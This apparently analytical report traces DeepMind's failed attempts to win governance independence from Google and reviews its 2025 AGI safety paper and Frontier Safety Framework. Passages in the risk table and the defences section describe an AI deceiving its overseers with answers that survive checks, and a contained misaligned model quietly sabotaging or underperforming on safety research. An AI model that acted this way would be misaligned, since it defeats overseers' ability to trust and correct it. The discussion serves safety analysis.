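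Hodson reported that this board was based on a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up and both companies signed before the sale. Under the agreement, Google would own DeepMind, but an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, it was independent of Google's management but not of DeepMind's.

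The board's power depended on someone deciding that AGI had arrived. No current model meets Hassabis's present standard for AGI, so a board using that standard would have had no say over Gemini, regardless of how much money Gemini earned or how much harm it could do. Under Legg's lower standard of minimal AGI, the board's control might begin years earlier.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met once, in 2015, when Musk hosted it at the offices of SpaceX, his rocket company. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, also attended. Mallaby told Mounk that Suleyman warned that when AI took people's jobs, they would come after its makers with pitchforks. Schmidt replied that new jobs had always replaced the old ones.

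That December, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, which they had founded so that Google and DeepMind would not control AGI alone. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis was furious that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans as invited guests and then used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby told Mounk, less precisely, that the meeting was a disaster because Musk, who chaired it, "had set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind". The book's order of events is safer to rely on, because Musk and Altman announced OpenAI only after the board met.

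The meeting exposed a practical problem with outside oversight. Board members need to understand AI and see the laboratory's plans, but the wealthy technologists who understood AI well in 2015 were also the people most likely to start or fund a competitor. DeepMind could have looked for members with no stake in the industry, but few of them would have known enough to challenge its scientists. Google now also had a good reason to distrust any outsider with access to its secrets.

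### Project Mario and the board of nine

DeepMind's leaders tried again that autumn to gain independence from Google, which was reorganising itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, with separately run companies beneath it. DeepMind wanted to be one of these companies, on special terms, and its leaders called the negotiations Project Mario. The talks began before OpenAI was announced, when DeepMind's founders could still expect that whoever governed their laboratory would govern the first AGI.

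Mallaby describes a plan, which the negotiators called "3-3-3", for a board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members, so no group could have controlled AGI by itself. Google would have kept its ownership of DeepMind and a third of the votes.

Suppose the nine-member board decides by simple majority, and DeepMind has finished a powerful new system. Alphabet's three directors want to put it into Google's search engine next month, and DeepMind's three want to delay it for six months of safety tests. Each side needs two of the three independent directors to reach five votes. The table shows what happens if the dispute takes a different form.

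| Before the independents vote | For delay | For release | Independents needed to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind wants delay, Alphabet wants release | 3 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One DeepMind director joins Alphabet | 2 | 4 | All 3 |
| Two DeepMind directors join Alphabet | 1 | 5 | Delay is impossible |
| DeepMind and Alphabet both want release | 0 | 6 | Delay is impossible |

If each independent is 60% likely to support the delay, and they decide separately, the delay passes about 65% of the time in the first case and only about 22% of the time in the second. So the founders would have needed to stay united to have much chance of winning a vote.

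The case where DeepMind and Alphabet agree matters most in a race. If a competitor were about to release a similar system, both might want to hurry, and together they could outvote the independent members six to three. The independents would have decided the outcome only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. The plan would therefore have protected DeepMind from being rushed by Google, but it would not have protected the public if both wanted to rush.

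The independent seats were also insecure because English company law ordinarily lets shareholders remove a director by majority vote, and Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. Google would have had to give up that power to make the seats secure. It would also still have paid for DeepMind's computers, so a director who opposed Google on a release might soon have had to ask it for more chips.

Mallaby told Mounk that the talks failed because a profit-making company could not accept outsiders with a say over its proprietary technology. That objection is commercially reasonable, since three independent directors who had not paid for the research could have kept Google's most important product off the market. But the founders would have considered a board without this power useless.

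Hodson describes a review panel at DeepMind's health division that lacked such power. Suleyman set up the division in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, with a panel of prominent outsiders to review its work. One of them, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. People familiar with the event said he thought the panel was mostly for show, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, said its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken suggested.

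In November 2018, five days after news of a new Google health division, DeepMind announced that its health team would join the division. Partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patients' data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. DeepMind told Hodson that it had not yet transferred any contracts and would not do so without the hospitals' consent. The panel could criticise the transfer but had no vote to stop it. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the founder who pressed Google hardest for a safety board.

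### A company without shareholders

The negotiators also considered changing DeepMind's legal structure. Olson reported that at a 2017 retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a term of their own with no legal meaning. They later settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members hold the powers that shareholders would have elsewhere, and each promises a small sum towards its debts if it closes.

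Under this plan, the new company's members and directors would have controlled AGI. Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to use the technology, as long as it respected certain ethical limits, including bans on use in weapons and surveillance. Google had already promised in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, so the founders presumably wanted a firmer promise.

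For DeepMind, the new legal form's main advantage over 3-3-3 was that Google could no longer use its ownership to remove directors. But the form alone would not have made the laboratory answer to the public. The choice of members mattered more, because the three founders would have controlled AGI if they were the members, while members from governments or universities would have spread power more widely.

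Google would have kept most of the commercial benefit but lost ownership, and with it the power to redirect the research. It would also have had to keep funding DeepMind, which Hodson reported lost £282 million in 2017, after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Google would have found such losses harder to justify for a laboratory that might refuse its requests than for one it owned and could eventually profit from.

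The plan is also limited evidence of Hassabis's interest in collaboration, because the exclusive licence would have prevented other companies from using DeepMind's technology. None of these proposals would have brought in OpenAI or another country's researchers. The founders were asking for independence from Google, which doesn't show that they wanted to build AGI with rivals.

DeepMind registered two new companies in 2019, expecting to split from Google, according to former employees whom Olson interviewed. Her sources said the talks picked up in 2020, when the two sides and outside lawyers discussed details such as whether they would share computer code. These preparations took time and money, so DeepMind's leaders probably believed they had a chance of succeeding.

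### A billion dollars from outside

Mallaby reports that Hoffman offered $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. Hoffman had been a guest at the SpaceX meeting that so angered Hassabis. The money could have paid for research if Google withdrew its support. It could also have made the founders' threat to leave more believable, which might have won them better terms from Google.

The offer did not settle who would control AGI. Google owned DeepMind and its code and supplied its computers. Unless Google agreed to a separation, the founders could use outside money only to resign and start a new company with whichever colleagues followed them. Many might have followed, since Hodson found that employees often felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. The new company would still have needed to decide how much power to give its investors, and Hoffman or later backers might have gained the control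 that Google had.

Hoffman's $1 billion would also not have funded DeepMind for long. DeepMind lost about $360 million in 2017, at that year's exchange rate, so the money would have covered less than three years of similar losses. At the launch, Mallaby put Google's spending on DeepMind's research in London at nearly $1 billion a year, a rate at which the money would have lasted little more than a year. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits the sale with giving DeepMind a steady source of cash that OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for.

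*Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic managed to raise enough money as separate companies, though with difficulty. This weakens the claim that DeepMind could only have survived inside Google. But both raised large sums from big technology companies, including Microsoft in OpenAI's case and Amazon and Google in Anthropic's. An independent DeepMind would probably have needed a similar partner, which would have wanted something in return.

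### Google's refusal and the merger

In April 2021, after more than five years of negotiation, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the talks had ended without a separation. The founders had obtained no independent votes over AGI. Olson reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

Their position had weakened during those years. Hodson described Larry Page, a Google founder and then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser. Pichai replaced Page in December 2019, and Suleyman left DeepMind the same month. According to *Book review*, the biography records tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. These changes may have made a refusal more likely, although Google would have had the same commercial objection under any chief executive.

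After this, Hassabis pursued influence inside Google instead of formal independence from it. His stated reasons are mostly practical. He had refused Musk's bid because AGI research needs computing power, and in his August 2026 message to staff he wrote that Google was "the only company that has the full stack", meaning everything from data centres to finished products. Staying also spared him the constant fundraising he had disliked before the sale. But this influence depends on his standing with whoever runs Google, because an adviser can try to persuade Pichai but can't vote against him as an independent director could.

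In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The merger gave Hassabis more researchers and direct responsibility for Google's main AI models, but it also made DeepMind central to Google's business, so a separation would have been much more expensive for Google than in 2015.

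Around the same time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. He had wanted a slow scientific project with no rivals, and he was now running Google's response to a rival. The date of the remark is a little uncertain. *Book review* quotes the book as placing it about five months after ChatGPT appeared, but Mallaby said at his book launch that the conversation took place right after the announcement.

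### The reshuffle of August 2026

Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post on 5 August 2026. Kavukcuoglu took charge with the lower title of senior vice president, and Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis told staff that the move was his own decision, and Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time.

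*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that power was moving from London to Mountain View and the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that managers had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Some employees wondered whether he would eventually leave.

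Google denied that power was shifting to California. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research. The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since DeepMind could keep its London office and choose its own research topics while Google decides what the laboratory builds and when to release its work. Hassabis had also reported to Pichai, so Kavukcuoglu's reporting line was not new. DeepMind lost its separate chief executive, and the top job moved to California. These changes support the engineers' account, but they do not prove that Google planned to absorb the laboratory.

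On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop, an independent research company. It is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not necessarily best for profits. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar. Google invested in Dean's company and agreed to supply it with computing power. Google could agree to this because Dean was starting something new, whereas DeepMind's founders had asked it to give up control of research it already owned.

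### How far to trust the accounts

Mallaby had the closest view, since he interviewed Hassabis for about 30 hours and received leaked documents from inside the company, which he could check against what people told him. Documents from the period are better evidence than memories because the founders wrote them before they knew how the negotiations would end. But whoever leaked them may have chosen ones that favoured a particular side. Mallaby told Mounk that the documents cover three years of negotiations, while Olson's sources say the talks lasted more than five, so her reporting is the better guide to the final stage.

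Mallaby also likes Hassabis, whom he described to Mounk as "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". Fortune (2026) reported that when the two men shared a stage in London in April 2026, someone there asked Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis. Mallaby's admiration doesn't keep him from reporting several things that do Hassabis little credit, including the failure of his long attempt to protect AGI from commercial control. The admiration matters more when Mallaby explains why Hassabis wanted independence, because the documents can show what Hassabis asked for more easily than why he asked for it.

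Hodson talked to 25 people for his report, including current and former employees and investors, but most would not give their names, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. Only one source, a person who knew about the sale, supports his most important claim, that the Ethics Board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of AGI. When Hodson published the report in 2019, the board had not met for about four years, according to Mallaby, and the founders had spent most of that time seeking a different arrangement. The two accounts may both be correct, since a contract can remain in force while nobody uses it. But the founders would have had little reason to negotiate for so long if they had been confident in their contract.

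Olson also relied mainly on unnamed people, although company registrations support part of her account. Her report and Mallaby's agree on the main point, that DeepMind sought a more independent structure and Google refused. The engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the August changes from inside the laboratory, but they may not have known what Pichai and Hassabis had agreed. Several were also unhappy with the company for other reasons, including its defence work.

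The founders' motives are harder to judge than their actions. They may have wanted independent directors because they thought no company should control AGI, and they may also have wanted freedom from an owner who could cancel their research. The 3-3-3 plan would have served both aims. It would have given outsiders the power to overrule the founders, which people who wanted only control would be reluctant to offer. But it would also have given the founders three votes on a question that Google, as owner, could otherwise decide alone.

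### Independence in a race

An independent DeepMind could have refused some of Google's requests. It might have delayed a product or kept its technology out of military contracts, depending on which structure Google accepted. Its board could also have formally committed to the conditional pause that Trazzi demanded, which Hassabis had no power to do at Davos. On a 3-3-3 board, he would have needed the votes of the other DeepMind directors and two independent directors.

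DeepMind's plans for independence would not have slowed OpenAI. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no corporate owner, yet it still rushed to release ChatGPT. According to *Book review*, it had heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic was started by a group that had left OpenAI over safety. Mallaby told Mounk that each new laboratory promised to be more careful than the last and then competed with it. Independence from a large company did not remove the pressure to keep up with other developers.

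OpenAI's experience also shows that an independent board can lose its authority. In November 2023, its non-profit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. A DeepMind board that defied Google could have faced the same problem, since it would have relied on Google for computing power and rivals would have tried to hire its staff.

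In 2015 DeepMind was well ahead, so a board that controlled its pace would have had considerable control over the field's progress towards AGI. A strong board might also have reassured people who distrusted Google, although Musk distrusted Hassabis too. By 2026 DeepMind had several strong rivals, and without Google's money it could have fallen further behind them. Its board might have governed DeepMind well but had little effect on who built AGI first.

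Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, because hostile countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons and the early rivalry among American laboratories had little to do with China. If the race was avoidable, the failure to create a trusted board in 2015 may have done serious harm. If it was inevitable, the founders were planning how to govern a single project when they would soon need an agreement among several.

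## What the 2025 AGI safety paper assumes about other developers

In April 2025, when DeepMind had several strong rivals, its researchers published their fullest plan for building AGI safely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) runs to more than 100 pages before its references. Its 30 authors include Legg and Dafoe, but not Hassabis. They also include Lewis Ho, who had worked with Dafoe on the 2023 comparison of international institutions, and Alexander Turner, who has since resigned. The paper sets out what DeepMind should do with its own models and leaves most questions about other developers to governments and later work, although whether one company's plan succeeds in a race depends partly on what the others do.

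### Severe harm and the case for acting early

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" limits its plan to severe harm, meaning an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts, but a self-driving car crash doesn't, because ordinary cars regularly kill people. According to the paper, society should decide where to draw the line between these cases, not DeepMind.

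For most technologies, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favors releasing a product in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. Restricting a technology too early can do harm, and the paper cites airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But it rejects waiting for problems when the first accident could be a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation.

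"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls the resulting difficulty an evidence dilemma. A company that prepares before it has clear evidence may build unnecessary or unworkable safeguards, and one that waits may be too late. As a compromise, the paper proposes preparing now for dangers that can be foreseen from current methods. It defers more speculative dangers, including those specific to superintelligence, on the expectation that developers will see them coming in time to prepare. In a race, the time available depends partly on how fast rivals move.

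The plan addresses "Exceptional AGI", meaning AI that matches or outperforms 99 in 100 skilled adults across many kinds of mental work. This is much more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI, which only has to match most people. DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), also defines AGI more loosely, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A rival could meet that definition with a system much less capable than the one the plan describes.

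### Five assumptions about progress

Shah and colleagues base their choice of safety methods on five assumptions.

1. Developers will keep improving AI by the present route of more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and the authors think this could plausibly continue until 2030.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Programs for chess and Go passed the best players long ago.
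3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly come by 2030.
4. AI may take over enough AI research to make progress accelerate sharply.
5. General capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large sudden jumps.

Because AGI might come soon, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for an "anytime" plan, with safeguards that engineers can quickly add to the way they already build models. It proposes using AI to help supervise AI, since AI may surpass its human overseers. It also assumes that capabilities will grow smoothly, which would let researchers test safeguards on today's models and correct them as capabilities improve.

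The first assumption also implies that a newcomer using completely different methods is unlikely to overtake everyone, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects money and expertise to stay with present ones. DeepMind's serious rivals would then be companies with enormous data centres, which are few and easy to identify. The plan for misuse similarly assumes that dangerous capabilities will first appear in frontier models built by centralised developers. The paper admits that this plan could fail if people learned to assemble such capabilities from parts that anyone can copy.

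### Four areas of risk

| Risk area | What happens | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | A main subject of the plan |
| Misalignment | An AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | An AI gives answers it knows to be wrong but that survive human checks | A main subject of the plan |
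| Mistakes | An AI does harm without knowing it | An AI running a power grid burns out a line, unaware that it needed maintenance | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | AI gradually takes over political and economic decisions until people lose control | Left to future work and new institutions |

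A race between AI developers fits the paper's definition of a structural risk, because changing one company's behaviour might not prevent the harm. But the paper discusses structural risks for only about a page, and its examples of them, which range from AI companions to permanent dictatorships, do not include such a race.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives two reasons for leaving out structural risks. Each risk needs its own solution, and many require norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. The second reason is partly sound, since DeepMind can't write rules for OpenAI, but DeepMind is also a competitor and could say how it would respond if another company cut corners. The paper's authors, who include Dafoe and Ho, had the expertise to discuss this.

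### The defences

The misuse plan begins with tests of whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it can't, that is enough to show that it is safe to release. Once it passes a danger threshold like those in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities, and protect its weights from theft, because a thief could remove the refusals. Testers then try to break these defences. DeepMind gives them advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in.

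The paper describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which requires them to judge work they may not fully understand. The paper gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI could look for flaws, and a person would only have to judge the few lines it picked out.

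The second line of defence applies if the first fails. Developers limit the model's access and check its work, as they would with an employee who may be disloyal, so that it cannot do severe harm even if it tries.

Only the first line of defense, alignment, helps much with the next generation of AI. An aligned model can help to align its successor, but a contained, misaligned model might sabotage that research or do it badly, and people might not notice. A developer in a hurry could settle for containment because it makes the present model usable. The developer would then enter a period of faster progress without AI that it could trust to do safety research.

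Both plans are meant to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Developers in defence and other industries already write such cases. The simplest argument for an AI model is that it is too weak to cause severe harm. Once a model is capable enough to do so, developers must show that their safeguards would hold even if it were misaligned. DeepMind's researchers expect both arguments to fall short for highly capable systems, and the stronger ones they propose need much more research. One of these is the kind of mathematical proof that Hassabis hoped for in 2022. In 2025, his researchers considered such proofs feasible only for small neural networks.

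### Where other developers appear

Shah and colleagues address the race most directly in a short passage in the paper's introduction. They cite Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and accept that if a careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". This is milder than Hassabis's claim at Davos that pausing alone would be "no use". They treat the problem as outside the paper's scope because they are describing DeepMind's own approach. But they call broad agreement on standards crucial, and warn in their summary that competitive pressure could cause a "race to the bottom on safety".

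"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes governance as "equally if not more important" than the technical work. It gives the example of misuse, where an attacker can use one company's unprotected model even if another company protects its own.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also covers competition in its discussion of mistakes. Armed forces might deploy unreliable AI under pressure from their opponents, even where an error could be catastrophic. One remedy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous decisions, and the paper cites the agreement between American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two rivals accepted this limit without merging their programmes or trusting each other very far, though it covers only one decision.

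Security measures can slow down development, and "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes using tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when the delay is justified. This makes the plan easier for a company to follow while competing. The paper accepts that never building AGI would prevent its harms, but says the decision to forgo better healthcare, education and science would need "significant evidence and careful consideration". That puts the burden of proof on people who would stop AGI altogether. It does not settle whether a shared pause of a year or two would be worthwhile, since a pause would only delay the benefits.

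In the announcement, Dragan and colleagues go a little further and call a coordinated international approach to governance "critical". They mention DeepMind's work with government AI institutes and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices, but they do not say what the international approach should require. Neither the announcement nor the paper proposes Hassabis's joint project, so they are not evidence that DeepMind's researchers share his preference for one.

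### Whether DeepMind is ahead, level or behind

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" does not state whether its authors expect DeepMind to lead. The plan does not require a lead of a certain length, and it has no separate instructions for a company that has fallen behind. Its value would still change with DeepMind's position relative to other developers.

If DeepMind is ahead, its safeguards protect the world's most dangerous models, but if other developers are level with it, an attacker can choose whose model to target. In an invented example, five companies have equally capable models, and an attacker tries each in turn. Four companies, including DeepMind, each have a 99% chance of blocking the attacker, and the fifth has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 52% chance of getting through somewhere. Raising DeepMind's figure from 99% to 99.9%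 would reduce that chance by less than half a percentage point, while raising the weakest company's figure to 99% would reduce it to about 5%. This difference shows why the 2025 paper favors having every frontier developer adopt the safeguards.

If DeepMind is behind, as it seemed to be in August 2026, another developer has the model most useful to an attacker. The plan would still reduce the danger of DeepMind's own systems escaping its control, which exists even if a rival has a better model. A company that is behind also gets some early warning by watching what goes wrong at the leading companies.

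The anytime approach suits a company in any of these positions because it doesn't require a long pause, but it gives less guidance about when to stop. A laboratory close to AGI that found a serious fault would have to decide whether to fix it and lose ground, and the size of its lead would then matter a great deal.

### How acceleration changes a lead

Two of the paper's assumptions seem to conflict. If AI improves smoothly, a developer that is slightly ahead should have only a slightly better model. If AI speeds up research, a short lead could become a large advantage. The assumptions are compatible because the paper measures smoothness against inputs such as computing power and research effort, and sets no limit on progress per calendar year. AI researchers who do ten years of work in one year can produce ten years of progress without any jump relative to the effort.

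Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and AI makes a developer's research ten times as fast once its models reach a certain level. The table gives each developer's position relative to that level, in years of progress at the original speed.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaches the level | 0 | −0.5 | 6 months of progress |
| Six months later, B reaches it | 5 | 0 | 5 years of progress |
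| Six months after that | 10 | 5 | 5 years of progress |

A six-month lead now equals five years of progress at the old rate. That might well be decisive, since A could have far better cyber weapons or scientific tools than B, and B could do little about it in time. No single step in A's research need have surprised A, but to B, and to any government watching A's product releases, the progress would look much like a sudden jump.

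B is still only six months behind on the calendar, so acceleration makes A's lead more powerful without giving A more time to be careful. If A stops for four months of tests just as it reaches the level, it keeps a two-month lead, which is then worth 20 months of progress at the old rate. If it stops for seven months, B overtakes it and gets the advantage instead. An outside examiner would also find it difficult to keep up, because during the 30-day review in Hassabis's July 2026 plan, research would advance as far as it used to in ten months.

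The result changes if B can use A's AI. If A sells its new model immediately and B's research speeds up just as much, the gap stays at six months of progress at the old pace, which B can now cover in about 18 days. Theft of the weights could have a similar effect. A company that wanted a decisive lead would therefore have a reason to keep its best models for its own researchers.

Shah and colleagues use a growth model from economics to ask whether acceleration could cause further acceleration. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is θ*A*^(−β)*I*^λ, where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, then *I* = *cA*, because better software does more research on the same chips. The growth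 rate is then θ*c*^λ*A*^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. With β set at 1, for example, an *r* of 1.2 raises the growth rate by about 15% at every doubling, and an *r* of 0.83 lowers it by about 11%.

The second value is an estimate from computer chess, the field with the best data, and has a standard error of 0.15. Estimates from four other areas of software had a median above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The authors conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is plausible. They note that the model overestimates growth by leaving out the need for experiments and underestimates it by leaving out any increase in chips.

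In a race between two developers with equal numbers of chips, the same ratio affects whether the leader's advantage grows. If *r* is above 1, the developer with better software also improves it at a faster percentage rate, so its lead widens. If *r* is below 1, the follower gradually closes the proportional gap. Nobody has measured *r* for frontier AI research well enough to say which will happen.

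### The evidence from 2026

Researchers had much better evidence about acceleration by November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

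A sevenfold change looks close to the paper's fast scenario, but AI may not have caused most of it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used much more computing power. Those gains could have arrived together without automated researchers. If so, progress was smoother relative to its inputs than the dates of OpenAI's models suggest, as expected under the fifth assumption. Rivals would still have faced a competitor that improved abruptly after seeming stuck.

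Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in the value of a lead.

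METR's study of Anthropic gives a more direct estimate. The researchers found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence the researchers considered most informative.

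If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. Across METR's range, it equals between about seven and 17 months. That advantage is much smaller than the five years in the tenfold example, and rivals using AI in their own research would reduce it. The evidence supports the assumption that AI can accelerate AI research, but it does not yet show that a lead of a few months is decisive.

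Whether the acceleration will keep building on itself is less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress attributable to AI. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. She calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

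Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about compounding. For the process to sustain itself, better AI must do more research work, that work must add to total research effort even when chips are scarce, and the effort must produce still better AI. He thinks the doubling is strong evidence for the first step but only slight evidence for the second. Researchers still have enough computing power for experiments, but they might run out later. If they do, the developer with the most chips could overtake one with better software, which would favour a company with as much computing power as Google.

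### The criticism of the plan's scope

When the researchers posted a summary of the plan on an AI safety forum, one reader praised the anytime approach but thought the willingness of DeepMind's leaders to make moderate sacrifices for safety was a bigger problem than the quality of its plans. The reader said the same of Anthropic. When asked what the safety team should do differently, the reader didn't know and said the answer might be nothing.

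A second reader asked whether DeepMind would halt frontier research if it could not make a good safety case, and whether the safety team could veto a dangerous system. This reader thought that if either answer was no, the plan would do nothing meaningful to protect people from DeepMind itself. If both were yes, DeepMind should publicly support a global treaty with the same rules. Another participant disagreed that meaningful protection required these commitments, arguing that a moderate safety budget could greatly reduce the danger without them.

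Nobody in the discussion answered the two questions for DeepMind. In their announcement, Dragan and colleagues describe a council led by Legg that analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures. Its recommendations carry less force than a veto would, and because the founders failed to win independence from Google, the researchers have no outside board to appeal to.

The authors' replies concerned the technical methods. One critic said that using AI to supervise AI assumes the supervisor is already aligned. An author answered that researchers try to design the rules of a debate between two models so that honesty is a winning strategy, and that there are theorems for simplified versions of the game. The author conceded that models may not behave as the theorems predict in actual training. The critic also doubted that an imperfectly aligned model could align a better one, and the author replied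 that a more powerful model might be better at finding situations where its successor would misbehave. If the critic is right, the plan has a serious weakness even with only one developer.

The more general criticism is that a technical plan without a plan for coordination fails if rivals ignore it. This is largely correct for misuse, as the paper acknowledges, because attackers can go to the least careful company. The criticism is weaker for misalignment, because a developer that keeps its own AI under control removes one possible source of catastrophe. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three laboratories lowered the danger noticeably. But controlling its own AI would not let a developer protect anyone from a rival's system that had escaped control, and the danger would be greatest if that rival were ahead.

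Publishing the plan may also influence rivals without an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because safety work slows them down. If DeepMind shows rivals how to make a model safer with little delay, they have less reason to skip the work. The anytime safeguards suit this well because any company using current methods could adopt them. Competitors most need an agreement on more burdensome precautions.

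An agreement would in turn need technical content. Hassabis said at Stanford that leading scientists could not agree on a short list of checks for AI, and his researchers' tests and safety cases could go on that list. Pachocki proposed something similar in November 2026, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each company would commit not to pass common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

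Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A company that reached a limit on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the delay to find better ways to train its next model. So the limits would also have to cover finished models, with tests and safeguards like those in the DeepMind plan. They would have to apply to Google too, and DeepMind's safety researchers have no authority to commit the company to them.

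## The Frontier Safety Framework and the conduct of rivals

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns some of Google researchers' ideas about tests and safeguards into company policy. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest on Google DeepMind's public list. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses that version's two kinds of threshold.

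### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. It calls each such set of abilities a critical capability level. Version 3.1 of the framework added tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Each critical level has a recommended level of security for the model's weights, on a scale from the research institute RAND. Higher security levels protect against stronger attackers.

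| Threshold | What the model can do | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, tracked | Help people with modest resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Case by case |
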